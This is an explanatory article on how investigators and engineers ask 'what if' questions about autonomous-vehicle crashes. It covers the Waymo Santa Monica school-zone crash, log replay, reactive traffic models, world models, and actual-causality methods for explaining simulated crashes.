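A human driving at 10 mph would not have hit her, even with slower reactions than the software. Waymo's car would also have stopped in time from 15 mph. That result doesn't depend on the assumed braking force, as long as the force is constant. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so a car that slows from 17 mph to 6 mph over some distance could stop completely over the same distance from $\sqrt{17^2 - 6^2}$, or 15.9 mph.

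The difference between 15 and 17 mph attracted attention because part of the school zone has a 15 mph limit. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* noted that the limit had risen to 25 mph only about 40 feet before the crash site. The car may well have obeyed both limits, and NHTSA is looking into whether it did. If it braked at 7 m/s², it started braking about 12 feet before the impact, so it had roughly 28 feet to speed up from 15 to 17 mph. That takes an acceleration of only 0.75 m/s², which a passenger would hardly notice. But a careful driver might not start to speed up at that point just because the sign allows it.

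One reply is that real drivers near schools are not very careful. After the crash, Leonora Camner of Santa Monica Families for Safe Streets, a local campaign group, said that speeding and distracted human drivers were the most persistent threat to children. Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash* reports that she also credited Waymo's cars with consistent speeds and faster reactions. The table partly supports her argument, because an attentive driver going the legal 25 mph would have hit the girl at about 25 mph, and a driver looking at a phone would have hit her at least as fast.

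This reply works if the standard is the average driver, but less well if it is the "careful and competent" driver of British law or the fully attentive driver Waymo chose for its own comparison. A driver who never looks away from the road would presumably also take notice of a school.

Judging Waymo by this crash also puts it at a disadvantage, for the same reason that judging human drivers by the Chandler crashes puts them at a disadvantage. People are discussing this case because a Waymo hit a child. If a Waymo had stopped in time for a child whom most humans would have hit, there would probably have been no federal investigation and no argument about what another driver would have done.

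### When should the simulation start?

Whether another driver would have avoided the Santa Monica crash depends mostly on when that driver takes over. If a human takes over as the girl comes into view, the car's speed and position are already fixed, so only reaction time and braking can make a difference, and software will usually do better. A human who takes over a few seconds earlier, with the queue and the school in view, can choose a lower speed and may then avoid the crash even with ordinary reactions.

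Starting the simulation even earlier, where the passenger got out, causes a different problem, because almost any change will then prevent the crash, even the passenger taking one second longer to shut the door. The girl ran from the Waymo's left and collided with its front right corner, so she had already crossed most of its width. At a running speed of 3 metres per second, she would have been clear of it within a few tenths of a second. A worse driver who happened to leave later would also have missed her.

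The Chandler method deals with this by ensuring that the encounter happens. Waymo's software chose its own speed for some time beforehand, but the researchers set the timing so that it could not avoid the encounter by luck. They could have modeled a human driver in Santa Monica the same way. The model driver would approach from the corner at whatever speed a careful person would choose, and the girl would run out when the car reached the same spot.

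Scanlon and colleagues distinguish between avoiding a conflict and responding to one that has begun, and they use NIEON, the model human, only to compare responses. Waymo's statement about Santa Monica appears to do the same, since its figure of 14 mph is what results if a human takes over at 17 mph and brakes 0.3 seconds later. In Chandler, by contrast, the software got credit for its behaviour before the emergency, and most of the crashes it avoided as a responder needed no emergency manoeuvre. The two comparisons therefore allow for caution by the software before a conflict, but not by the human.

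A fairer comparison would need data on how fast careful people drive past a queue of cars outside a school. Researchers could collect this with a roadside speed sensor on 24th Street during a few weeks of morning drop-offs. On the table's assumptions, an attentive human driving faster than about 13 or 14 mph would have hit the girl harder than the Waymo did, and one driving slower than that would have hit her more gently or not at all.

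## Why is it hard to ask "what if" of a recorded drive?

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern mathematics of causation, divides a counterfactual into three steps. An investigator first uses the record to infer the hidden conditions of the event, such as how alert a driver was (abduction). She then changes one thing while keeping those conditions the same (action), and computes what would have happened (prediction). All three steps rely on a model of what affects what, and several models can fit the same recording.

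Suppose a driverless car is approaching a traffic light at 15 metres per second (34 mph), with another car 20 metres behind it at the same speed. The light turns yellow. The driverless car starts braking one second later, and the car behind starts one second after that. Both brake at 6 m/s², and the second car stops five metres behind the first. Would it have been safe for the driverless car to brake as soon as the light changed?

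Let $a$ be the time when the driverless car starts braking and $b$ the time when the car behind does, both in seconds after the light changes. Here are two models of the driver behind:

$$\text{Model 1: } b = a + u \qquad\qquad \text{Model 2: } b = u$$

The hidden condition $u$ is this driver's delay. In Model 1, he reacts to the brake lights in front of him. In Model 2, he reacts to the traffic light and would have braked at the same moment whatever the driverless car did. The recording has $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, so $u = 1$ in Model 1 and $u = 2$ in Model 2. With those values, both models reproduce the recording exactly.

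Setting $a = 0$ gives $b = 1$ in Model 1 and $b = 2$ in Model 2. Because the cars brake equally hard, the final gap in metres is $20 - 15(b - a)$. This is again five metres in Model 1, but minus 10 in Model 2, which means the second car hits the first at about 25 mph.

Better sensors wouldn't show which model is right, since the models fit everything that happened equally well. Recordings of other drives would help, especially ones in which a car brakes with no traffic light nearby. They would almost certainly show that most drivers react to brake lights. But this driver may have been staring at the traffic light, and other people's drives can't rule that out.

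### When nobody else can react

Log replay amounts to Model 2. If the driverless car brakes earlier than in the recording, the car behind still follows its recorded path, and the simulation ends in a crash that a real driver would probably have avoided by slowing down. Engineers who trusted the result might teach the driverless car to brake later.

Replay can also make software look safer than it is. A driver who slowed to let the recorded car merge will slow in every replay, even when the new software hesitates so long that a real driver would have closed the gap. The Chandler study of fatal crashes treated fixed paths as a cautious assumption, which is reasonable for a driver who might have swerved away at the last moment, but not for one who was making room.

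*ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested replay on 2,636 nine-second scenes from a public collection of real driving. The researchers put the driverless car on a path that differed from the recorded one, for example by turning the other way or changing lanes, and replayed everyone else's recorded movements. The car was in at least one collision in 83% of the scenes. This rate is far higher than an ordinary test would produce, because the researchers chose scenes in which the new path would force a conflict. They also checked by hand that the other drivers could reasonably have avoided the collision.

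Replay is still common because it needs few resources and because real road users made every movement in it. *DriveMLP* (2026) describes driving software that its developers deliberately trained with replay. They measured good driving against the recorded driver's path, which would no longer be a valid standard if the surrounding traffic had behaved differently.

A 2026 competition on AlpaSim, a driving simulator from the chipmaker NVIDIA, also replays the other vehicles, according to *Lao Siji* (2026). A run scores zero if the tested car has an at-fault collision, but other collisions aren't penalised in the same way. This prevents a good score from being ruined when a replayed car, which can't brake in response, hits the tested car from behind. The rule could also excuse software that brakes hard for no reason, which is why Koopman objects to counting only at-fault crashes.

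### Simulated drivers who react

The obvious remedy is to replace the recorded drivers with simulated ones. Researchers train a neural network on recorded traffic to predict how each road user will move next, given the road and the vehicles nearby. The simulator moves everyone as predicted, then repeats the process. If the driverless car brakes early, the gap behind it shrinks, and the network will usually predict that the car behind will brake too.

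Zhang and colleagues tested six such models on their 2,636 scenes. The table compares four of them with replay, counting a collision only if the other driver was at fault.

| Other drivers | Collisions per scene, driverless car on a new path | Collisions per scene, model also drives that car | Accelerations beyond the test's limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 0.98 | | 0.2% |
| CTG | 0.62 | 0.25 | 10.9% |
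| VBD | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.01% |
| SMART | 0.14 | 0.01 | 9.7% |
| TrajTok | 0.14 | 0.01 | 3.2% |

The best models removed about 86% of the collisions but still left roughly one for every seven scenes, in conflicts that reasonable drivers could have avoided. The same models hardly ever crashed when they also controlled the driverless car, partly because they could then coordinate everyone's movements. Training on recorded traffic gives them little practice with a car that does something unexpected. Some of the improvement over replay may not be real, since SMART's drivers exceeded plausible acceleration limits about 10% of the time.

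Developers usually test the realism of these models with the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. The model receives one second of a real scene and simulates the next eight seconds 32 times (*UniMM*, 2025). The score depends on how likely the recorded speeds, distances and other features are, given those 32 simulations. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) points out that this likelihood is only an estimate of realism, because nobody knows the true distribution of human driving. In the 2025 challenge, collisions count for a quarter of the score and the time to a possible collision for a tenth (*Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, 2025).

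This test measures ordinary driving well but barely measures rare crashes. At three crashes per million miles, someone driving at 30 mph goes through about five million eight-second stretches for each crash. A model whose drivers never crash would therefore score about as well as one whose drivers crash as often as people do.

Researchers often treat zero collisions as the right result for simulated traffic. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) explicitly assumes in its comparisons that human drivers have almost no collisions, and Zhang and colleagues' test also treats fewer collisions as better. That makes sense for removing the absurd crashes of log replay. But a simulator full of perfect drivers would be useless for estimating how often a driverless car gets hit, so the Michigan researchers add human errors to their simulated traffic.

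A model that matches recorded paths more closely doesn't always react better to changes. MTR had an average error of 2.5 metres against the recorded paths, compared with 1.9 for CTG, yet it had less than a quarter as many collisions when the driverless car took a new path.

### Views that no camera recorded

Simulated drivers are enough to test software that receives every road user's position directly. A complete driving system works from camera images and laser scans, so once the car leaves its recorded path, the system needs images from places where no camera has been.

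Neural reconstruction uses the original recording to create images from positions the camera never occupied. In a popular version, Gaussian splatting, a program represents the street as a huge number of soft, coloured blobs. It adjusts their positions, sizes, colours and transparency until pictures rendered from the recorded camera positions match the real images. It can then render the blobs from, say, two metres to the left of the original camera.

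The pictures are most reliable near the recorded path, where the program had real images to match. *RealEngine* (2025) tested driving software on reconstructed scenes. The software scored lower, by varying amounts, when it kept planning as the simulated car moved than when it planned several moments of driving at once. The drop could come from the software's mistakes building up or from flaws in the new images, and researchers can't tell which from the scores alone. *Cam2Sim* (2026) describes a more direct way to test the images. Software steers a car through a simulated copy of a recorded drive, using either the simulator's ordinary graphics or re-rendered images, so researchers can see which comes closer to the original drive.

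Reconstruction gets worse as the simulated car moves away from the recorded path. If the recording car only followed a van, its cameras never captured the van's front. When a simulated car overtakes the van, the renderer has to fill in the missing parts and may produce a smear. *RECAST* (2026) shows that rendering can change the result of a test. It ran one planner against another car that moved in exactly the same way each time, with all other traffic removed, and the outcome still depended on the method used to draw that car. A simulated crash can therefore be caused by the rendering rather than the driving software.

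The recording also leaves out anything the cameras couldn't see. A child may have been standing behind the van, for example. A simulation that drives round the van has to assume something about the space behind it, and most simulations will leave that space empty.

Better rendering also doesn't make the other drivers react. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) notes that much of the work on photorealistic scenes takes road users' decisions as given. However realistic it looks, a following car in a replay will still hit the car ahead if that car brakes earlier than it did in the recording.

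### Generated worlds

World models could solve both problems. A world model is a neural network trained on large amounts of video and other data to generate what the car's sensors would receive next, given what they have received so far and what the car does. It can invent the front of the van because it has learned from many other vans.

*The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a system that generates camera images and laser scans. The system builds on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind. Engineers can start from a recorded drive and send the car along a completely new route, or ask whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. Waymo says that the images stay realistic where pure reconstruction breaks down, but it gives no error figures. According to the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International, the British company Wayve claims that test results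 from its world model, GAIA-3, closely match those from real driving.

NVIDIA tested its world model, OmniDreams (2026), by running four versions of driving software through 501 scenes, first with reconstructed images and then with generated ones. The four versions ranked in the same order both times. This is encouraging, but three of them differed only in whether they used four cameras, two or one, and a fairly crude simulator might also rank those correctly. NVIDIA also used the same traffic model in both tests, so they compared only the images, not how other drivers behave.

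A deeper weakness is that the comparison used another simulator as its standard of truth. NVIDIA argues, fairly, that reconstruction is a good stand-in for reality near the recorded path. But generated images are most useful far from that path, where NVIDIA says reconstruction degrades. The standard is therefore least reliable where engineers most need to check the world model against it.

In a separate NVIDIA test of 574 scenes, one version of the software had a collision in 6.9% of runs, mostly at the rear (5.3% of runs). If the other cars were replaying the log, as they do in the AlpaSim competition, many of these rear collisions may have happened because the car behind couldn't brake.

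*ReactDrive* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on how other drivers react. Its world model first predicts where nearby road users will go if the car makes a given manoeuvre, then generates 4.8 seconds of video to match. When the car kept to its recorded path, other road users in the video strayed from their real paths by 10% less on average than in the best rival model's video on one dataset, and by 26% less on another.

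The researchers had no real reactions to compare with when they changed the car's path, so they showed people pairs of videos and asked in which one the other road users reacted more plausibly. People chose ReactDrive's video over a rival model's in 96% of 623 comparisons across five rivals.

Plausibility is a poor guide to rare crashes. A viewer would probably rate a video as less plausible if the driver behind never brakes, yet such drivers are a large part of what a safety test should cover. ReactDrive also predicts only one set of movements for the others in each situation and manoeuvre. If one driver in 100 would fail to notice the car braking, the model cannot represent that driver, however many videos it generates.

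The man crouching over the carpet would be hard for any world model to simulate. Suppose the recorded car passed beside him, and engineers ask what would have happened if it had been in his lane. The model has to generate his shape from the front. If it produces a more typical pedestrian, with a visible head and legs, the software will recognise him and the simulated car will stop. That stop depends on details the model generated, so it doesn't show whether the real car would have stopped.

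### Small differences grow

Even a good simulation drifts away from what would have happened. A car whose heading is wrong by one degree will be 0.8 metres off course after three seconds at 34 mph. Drivers correct many such errors by steering back towards the middle of the lane, but their decisions can also magnify them. Suppose a driver waiting to turn left goes only if the oncoming driverless car is at least five seconds away. If that car arrives 0.2 seconds later in the simulation than it did in reality, a gap of 4.9 seconds becomes 5.1, and the driver turns in front of it instead of waiting.

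Zhang and colleagues found that simulated drivers usually responded better to the driverless car when they updated their plans more often, but each update also adds a little error. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) compared driving software trained among simulated road users that react with software trained among replayed ones. The software trained among reacting users did over 23% better in the first second of a test. Between four and six seconds, the software trained on replay did better, perhaps because the simulated drivers had strayed too far from realistic behaviour to be useful for training. Training on a mixture of the two worked best.

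Many of these tests are also shorter than the events that matter. In the Cruise crash, nearly 17 seconds passed between the injured woman's first step into the road and the car's final stop, about twice as long as a run in the Waymo challenge. A simulation that started with her first step would have to correctly reproduce what the Nissan did, then her fall, then the Cruise car's second movement.

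The number of possible changes is another obstacle. To find out which elements of a scene mattered, investigators could remove every possible combination of them and simulate the scene each time. With $n$ elements, that takes $2^n$ runs, which is 1,024 for ten elements and about a billion for 30. If a ten-second run takes a third of a second to compute, a thousand processors would need four days for 30 elements and almost 12 years for 40.

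*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an approximation to search among the combinations. The obstacles in the paper stand still, so removing one leaves the others where they were. On a real street, removing a car might make the driver behind it speed up, so each run would also need a reliable model of how people react.

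### Checking an answer that nobody can observe

Once a car has braked, nobody can observe what would have happened if it had braked a second earlier. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Because of it, any claim about what would have happened can only be checked indirectly.

The simplest check is to change nothing and see whether the simulation reproduces the real event. In *Simulator realism* (2025), Raquel Urtasun, who runs the driverless-truck company Waabi, argues that matching overall statistics isn't enough, because a simulated truck could brake hard as often as a real one but for different reasons. Waabi instead recreates individual drives and compares the truck's simulated path with its real one, and claims a 99.7% match.

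That is impressive, but the published examples are ordinary lane changes and merges. If Waabi measures the remaining 0.3% error as a share of the distance driven, it comes to 1.5 metres after 500 metres, enough to turn a near miss into a collision. Above all, reproducing the real event doesn't show that a simulator can correctly answer a "what if" question, since both models of the driver at the traffic light would have scored 100%.

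Pairs of real and simulated drives can still reduce the amount of real testing that engineers need. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use them to correct an average from many cheap simulations. With $n$ pairs, $k$ further simulations and a correlation of $\rho$ between real and simulated results, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1 - \frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right)$$

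where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the real results. If $\rho$ is 0.9 and simulations are plentiful, about a fifth of the real drives give the same precision. This works for things that vary from drive to drive, such as how close the car comes to others. If none of the real drives contains a fatal crash, there is no correlation to estimate, and the method has nothing to correct the simulated crashes with. Luo and colleagues say that rare, extreme outcomes are not their focus.

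Engineers can also stage the alternative on a test track, using a dummy pedestrian or a soft replica of a car. Such tests provide strong evidence about brakes, sensors and software, and can expose errors in the simulator's physics. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compared a simulated car with a real one as both turned to face the other way. The simulated car spun at up to 208 degrees per second and the real one at 40. The simulator also produced sideways forces of about 4.9 g, which no tyre can generate on asphalt. Stunts are extreme, as are the last moments of many crashes. A staged test can't reveal what the driver behind would have done in the original drive, because a hired driver knows that something is about to happen.

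Matched events are better evidence of how people behave. Investigators could search a fleet's logs for similar approaches to a yellow light in which the car did brake at once, with another car about 20 metres behind. If they found 300 close matches and no collisions, the $3/n$ rule would put the chance of a collision below about 1%, with 95% confidence. But close matches are scarce, because each added criterion rules out most of the remaining recordings. The matches can also mislead if the software tends to brake early only when the driver behind already seems to be slowing. Even perfect matches would give the odds for drivers in general, not for the driver in the recording.

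When no more such evidence is available, investigators can at least calculate how much the answer depends on what they don't know. In the traffic-light example, changing the measured speed and gap by 5% in either direction doesn't change either model's result. Someone who used only Model 2 would therefore get a crash every time and might mistakenly treat that result as certain. To be useful, the range of results has to cover different models of the driver as well as different measurements.

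Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, found that such breadth is rare in simulator research. Of 235 studies that measured or tried to reduce the difference between simulation and reality, only 61 reported more than one of four kinds of measurement: what the sensors detect, how the software behaves, how the vehicle moves, and whether the outcome is safe. They warn that making a simulator more realistic in one respect doesn't show that a car would pass or fail the same tests on a real road.

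For the two cars at the light, the earlier stop is safe only if the driver behind starts braking less than 1.33 seconds after the driverless car does. If he takes longer, he hits it. Matched events could show how many drivers react that quickly, but the recording can't show whether this driver would have.

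## Can an algorithm name the causes of one crash?

"What if" questions are much easier to answer in a simulation where only the car moves. An engineer can delete one obstacle from a simulated crash and rerun it without having to predict how other drivers would react. A computer can repeat this thousands of times, but the engineer still has to give it a rule for deciding which obstacles caused the crash, and the most natural rule sometimes gives the wrong answer.

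### From "but for" to actual causality

Courts often use the "but for" test, under which one event caused another if both happened and the second wouldn't have happened without the first. By this test, the employee's inattention caused the Tempe crash if the car would have missed Elaine Herzberg had the employee been watching the road.

But suppose two arsonists each drop a lit match in a dry forest, and either match is enough to burn it down. The forest would still have burned without the first match, and the same is true of the second, so neither passes the test and the fire seems to have no cause. The test also fails when one event preempts another. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Her rock plainly broke the bottle, but her throw fails the test because Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later.

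Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell University, and Judea Pearl published a repair in 2001. Halpern (2015) simplified it in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. Both versions belong to the theory of actual causality, which deals with the causes of one particular past event rather than general tendencies such as "drunk driving causes crashes."

An investigator describes the event with variables, and with equations for how each variable depends on the others. In Halpern's version, a set of variables $X$ is a cause of an outcome $\varphi$ if $X$ really had the values in question and $\varphi$ really happened, if changing $X$ would have prevented $\varphi$, and if changing only part of $X$ would not have been enough. The repair is in the middle condition. While giving $X$ some other values $x'$, the investigator may hold any other variables $W$ at the values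 $w$ that they actually had:

$$[X \leftarrow x',\; W \leftarrow w]\;\neg\varphi$$

The formula means that $\varphi$ does not happen when $X$ and $W$ have these values. In the bottle example, the investigator holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If Suzy then doesn't throw, the bottle doesn't break, so her throw was a cause. Billy's throw wasn't a cause, because Suzy's rock breaks the bottle whether or not he throws.

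Holding facts fixed doesn't help with the arsonists, since both matches have to go before the forest survives. The two matches together are therefore the cause, and each is part of it. (Halpern and Pearl's earlier versions let the investigator imagine that one arsonist had stayed at home, which makes the other's match a cause by itself.)

The theory also assigns each element a degree of responsibility, which is 1 divided by the number of elements in the smallest cause that contains it, or 0 if no cause contains it. A lone arsonist has a responsibility of 1, each of two arsonists has 1/2, and each of ten has 1/10.

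Halpern admits that he knows no convincing way to show that any definition of causality is right. In one of his examples, two companies dump 100 kg and 60 kg of pollutant into a river, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kg to kill them, each company is a cause. If it takes 50 kg, the companies are a cause only when taken together. If it takes 80 kg, the first company is the only cause and the second has no responsibility, although the law would typically treat it as a contributor. A program could therefore apply the definition perfectly and still name different causes for a crash than a court would. Sokolsky and Stefani (2017) object that researchers keep adjusting such definitions to fit particular examples, when they should start from precise requirements.

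### Turning a crash into a set of switches

Elimelech and colleagues applied the theory to the simulated car that steers around circular obstacles. The car scans the track with lidar, and a neural network turns the scans into steering and acceleration. Each obstacle has a switch, which is 1 if the obstacle is in place and 0 if it is removed. An outcome variable is 1 if the car fails in the same way as in the original run. The simulator replaces the equations by computing the outcome for any setting of the switches, so nobody has to know what happens inside the network.

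The track has no switch, because the car can't drive without a track. The track's shape stays constant, so every explanation covers only why the car crashed on that particular track.

Only obstacles that the car observed before the crash can be part of an explanation. A car that crashes at the second obstacle can't have reacted to the fourth if it hadn't yet come within range. Unobserved obstacles can still affect the results. If the second obstacle is removed, the car may drive on and hit the fourth.

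Elimelech and colleagues also had to define when two crashes are the same failure, and they chose to count them as the same if the car hits the same obstacle in both. If any crash counted, removing one obstacle might send the car into another obstacle, and the algorithm would register no difference. If only an identical path counted, the slightest change in steering would count as preventing the crash.

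That definition works well on a track, but it would be too crude for a street. If removing a parked van meant that a car hit a cyclist at 5 mph instead of 30, the car would still have hit the same cyclist, so the van would not count as a cause. An engineer could add impact speed to the definition, but would then have to choose a threshold, and that choice could change which causes the algorithm names.

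### Reproducing a crash and preventing it

A sufficient explanation is a minimal set of obstacles that reproduces the crash when all other obstacles are removed. A necessary explanation is a minimal set of obstacles whose removal from the original scene prevents that crash. A necessary explanation is an actual cause in Halpern's sense, where the only change allowed is removing obstacles.

In an example from Yaacov and colleagues, the car hits obstacle 6. It still does so with only obstacles 3, 5 and 6 on the track, or with only 1, 5 and 6, so each trio is a sufficient explanation. Removing only obstacle 3 from the full scene doesn't prevent the crash, because obstacle 1 can take its place, much like the second arsonist's match. Removing both 1 and 3 does prevent it, so together they are a necessary explanation, and each has a responsibility of 1/2. The crash would not happen with only these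 two on the track.

Removing obstacle 6, which the car hit, would also have prevented the crash, but its presence explains the crash no better than a pedestrian's presence explains a road death. In their experiments on necessary explanations, Yaacov and colleagues therefore never remove the obstacle that the car hit.

Obstacle 5 is in both trios, so removing it would break up both. The car might still hit obstacle 6, though, because the remaining obstacles could steer it there by another route. A few sufficient explanations are therefore not enough to work out the necessary ones, and the computer has to test each removal in the full scene.

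The two kinds of explanation have different uses. An engineer who wants to know what would have prevented the crash needs a necessary explanation. An engineer who wants more examples of a rare failure can use the other kind, keeping obstacles 3, 5 and 6 and varying everything else. One crash would then yield many related ones to train on, which could help with the curse of rarity. But none of the experiments retrained the car on such scenes, so nobody has shown that doing so would reduce crashes.

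A crash counts as "prevented" here when the car no longer fails in the same way, even if the removal makes it hit obstacle 2 instead of obstacle 6. Before relying on a necessary explanation to make a scene safe, an engineer should check that the car reaches the end of the track after the removal.

### A guided search

To be certain of finding the smallest sufficient explanation, Elimelech and colleagues wrote an exhaustive search that simulates every combination of the observed obstacles. Their faster method first estimates which obstacles matter:

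1. It removes random groups of obstacles, for example 100 or 200 times, and simulates each result. These runs are the samples.
2. It keeps the groups whose removal ended the original crash, except for any group that contains a smaller one.
3. It gives each obstacle an estimated responsibility of 1 divided by the size of the smallest remaining group that contains it.
4. It clears the track and puts obstacles back in order of responsibility until the original crash happens again.
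5. If the engineer chooses, it then tries every subset of those obstacles to find the smallest one that reproduces the crash. This step is called minimisation.

They tested both methods on 32 crashes that a falsification program had found. The table gives medians, with eight crashes in each row.

| Obstacles on the track | Exhaustive search: runs | Obstacles in its explanation | Guided, 100 samples: runs | Obstacles in its explanation | Guided with minimisation, 200 samples: runs | Obstacles in its explanation |
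|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 2 | 105 | 5 | 237 | 2 |
| 9 | 192 | 2.5 | 105 | 5.5 | 342 | 2.5 |
| 12 | 1,024 | 3 | 109 | 9 | 335 | 3 |
| 15 | 1,152 | 3 | 109 | 9.5 | 399 | 3 |

Without minimisation, the guided search was hardly slower with 15 obstacles than with six, but most of the obstacles in its longer explanations were irrelevant. Adding minimisation produced a smallest explanation for every crash. With 200 samples, this took about a third as many runs as exhaustive search when there were 12 or 15 obstacles, but more than exhaustive search when there were six or nine. With only 100 samples and 15 obstacles, the ranking was so poor that minimisation brought the total to 1,261 runs, more than exhaustive search.

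### Is the saving "orders of magnitude"?

King's College London's news item about the work, *Driverless cars are on the rise* (2026), is more enthusiastic, crediting the algorithm with finding an explanation with "orders of magnitude less computational effort" than the baseline. With 15 obstacles, the algorithm needed 109 runs against the baseline's 1,152, which is one order of magnitude fewer, but its explanation was three times too long. For an explanation of the right length, the saving is a factor of 2.9. The saving reaches two orders of magnitude only if one ignores the 100 samples and compares the nine remaining runs with 1,152, but the search can't start without the samples.

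The figure of 1,152 runs also overstates how long exhaustive search took for half of the crashes with 15 obstacles. Trying every combination always takes a power of two runs, so 1,152 can't be the count for any single crash. It is the median of eight crashes, halfway between the fourth and fifth counts, and the only two powers of two with that midpoint are 256 and 2,048. Exhaustive search therefore took at most 256 runs for half of the crashes, presumably because the car had observed eight or fewer of the obstacles. The guided search uses 200 runs for samples alone, so it could have saved about a fifth of the runs at best for those crashes.

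The exhaustive search is also a weak opponent, because it keeps going after it has found the answer. A program could instead try all single obstacles first, then all pairs, then all trios, and stop at the first set that reproduces the crash. With 11 observed obstacles and a smallest explanation of three, this takes at most

$$1 + 11 + \binom{11}{2} + \binom{11}{3} = 232$$

runs, which is fewer than the 399 of the guided search and guarantees the smallest explanation.

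Testers can use even fewer runs if they don't insist on the smallest set. They can remove obstacles one at a time, leave out each one if the crash still happens without it, and stop when removing any remaining obstacle would prevent the crash. With 15 obstacles this takes at most 120 runs. It might miss a smaller set that can be found only by removing two obstacles at once, but engineers could probably accept that. *Causality-driven test case minimisation for cyber-physical systems* (Foster, Poskitt and Latimer, 2026) addresses a similar task for industrial control systems, where a random test may contain a long series of manipulations and only some of them matter. The King's and Rice experiments don't compare the guided search with one-at-a-time removal.

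### Moving obstacles instead of removing them

The guided search depends on the quality of its ranking, and ranking by removal is crude. In an example from *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), removing any one of obstacles 0, 5, 7, 8 and 9 prevents the crash. All five therefore have a responsibility of 1, although the only sufficient explanation consists of 7, 8 and 9.

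Their solution is to move obstacles rather than delete them, and to give more responsibility to obstacles that need to move less. Let $d$ be the distance between the original scene and the nearest scene in which a change involving that obstacle, with no unnecessary changes to others, prevents the crash. The new measure is

$$\text{responsibility} = \frac{1}{1+d}$$

A program estimated it from 200 random scenes:

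| Obstacle | Responsibility by removal | Responsibility by distance | Implied distance $d$ | In the sufficient explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.11 | Yes |
| 9 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.52 | Yes |
| 7 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.82 | Yes |
| 5 | 1 | 0.38 | 1.63 | No |
| 0 | 1 | 0.36 | 1.78 | No |

The new ranking puts the three relevant obstacles first, so the search finds the explanation as soon as it has put those three back. The old measure is nearly a special case of the new one. When $d$ is the number of obstacles changed, the new measure gives lower values (1/2 instead of 1 for one obstacle) but keeps the same order.

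The test used 1,500 crashes on 15 types of track, with 10 to 14 obstacles each. Twelve types were in LiteRacer, the simulator from the first experiments, and three were in MetaDrive, another driving simulator. Each came with its own neural controller. Ranking by distance consistently led to an explanation in fewer runs than ranking by removal, often far fewer.

On a second measure, the ranking's average score across all the tests doubled, from 0.17 to 0.34. To compute this score, the program records what fraction of all the sufficient explanations is complete as it puts obstacles back in order, then averages this fraction over the whole process. Ranking 12 obstacles at random would score about 0.23 if every explanation contained three obstacles, and about 0.18 if every explanation contained four. The old ranking may therefore have been little better than chance, which would explain why the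 first guided search had to put back so many irrelevant obstacles.

Distance is easy to measure when every object is a circle on a track. On a street, the engineer would have to compare moving a van by a metre with moving a pedestrian by a metre, or with making the sun a little lower. The choice of units would determine which of them is assigned the most responsibility.

### Finding out what would have prevented the crash

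For necessary explanations, Yaacov and colleagues compared a guided search with a better exhaustive search, which tries small sets first and stops as soon as it succeeds. They again used 1,500 crashes, now with 15 to 19 obstacles each, and made sure the car had observed every obstacle. The table averages their results over the tracks in each simulator.

| Simulator | Obstacles | Exhaustive search: runs | Guided search: runs | Saving |
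|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteRacer | 15 | 323 | 169 | 48% |
| LiteRacer | 19 | 1,119 | 746 | 33% |
| MetaDrive | 15 | 494 | 390 | 21% |
| MetaDrive | 19 | 704 | 624 | 11% |

The guided search needed fewer runs on every track, by factors between 1.05 and 4.6. But it saved a smaller percentage with 19 obstacles than with 15, although a guided search ought to help most in crowded scenes. On one narrow LiteRacer track, four extra obstacles increased the number of runs it needed from 161 to 2,076. The method saves time, but it doesn't overcome the rapid growth in the number of combinations.

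The more practical test was whether a necessary explanation helps to find a small change that prevents the crash. The program used a third of its runs to find necessary explanations and the rest to move the obstacles in them. The test compared the program with random search and with DeCaF, an earlier method from another group. DeCaF learns from simulated successes and failures to predict which scenes are safe, then looks for a safe one close to the crash. Random search moves obstacles at random and keeps the closest scene without that crash.

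In LiteRacer, random search succeeded every time, so the test was too easy to show that necessary explanations improve the chance of success. On the harder MetaDrive tracks, with 100 runs per crash, the new method succeeded for about 80% of crashes, random search for 57% and DeCaF for 47%.

Necessary explanations also led to smaller changes to the scene. With 400 runs per crash, the new method's scenes were closer to the original than those of both competitors on almost every track. On the narrow LiteRacer track with 19 obstacles, for example, the average distance from the original was 0.42, compared with 0.67 for DeCaF and 1.03 for random search. The new method took about as long as random search, typically 10 to 20 minutes per crash, and DeCaF took longer.

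This is the best evidence so far that causal reasoning is useful here. A small change to the scene is more informative than a large one. If moving one parked car by half a metre prevents a crash, an engineer knows where to look for the cause. Moving every vehicle shows only that the crash was avoidable.

### How earlier methods differ

King's College London also presents the work as the first use of actual causality on AI-controlled machines in the physical world. That claim holds only if it is limited to control by AI, because *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality using Abstraction-Refinement* (Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2024) had already used Halpern and Pearl's definition to look for the root causes of safety violations in cyber-physical systems.

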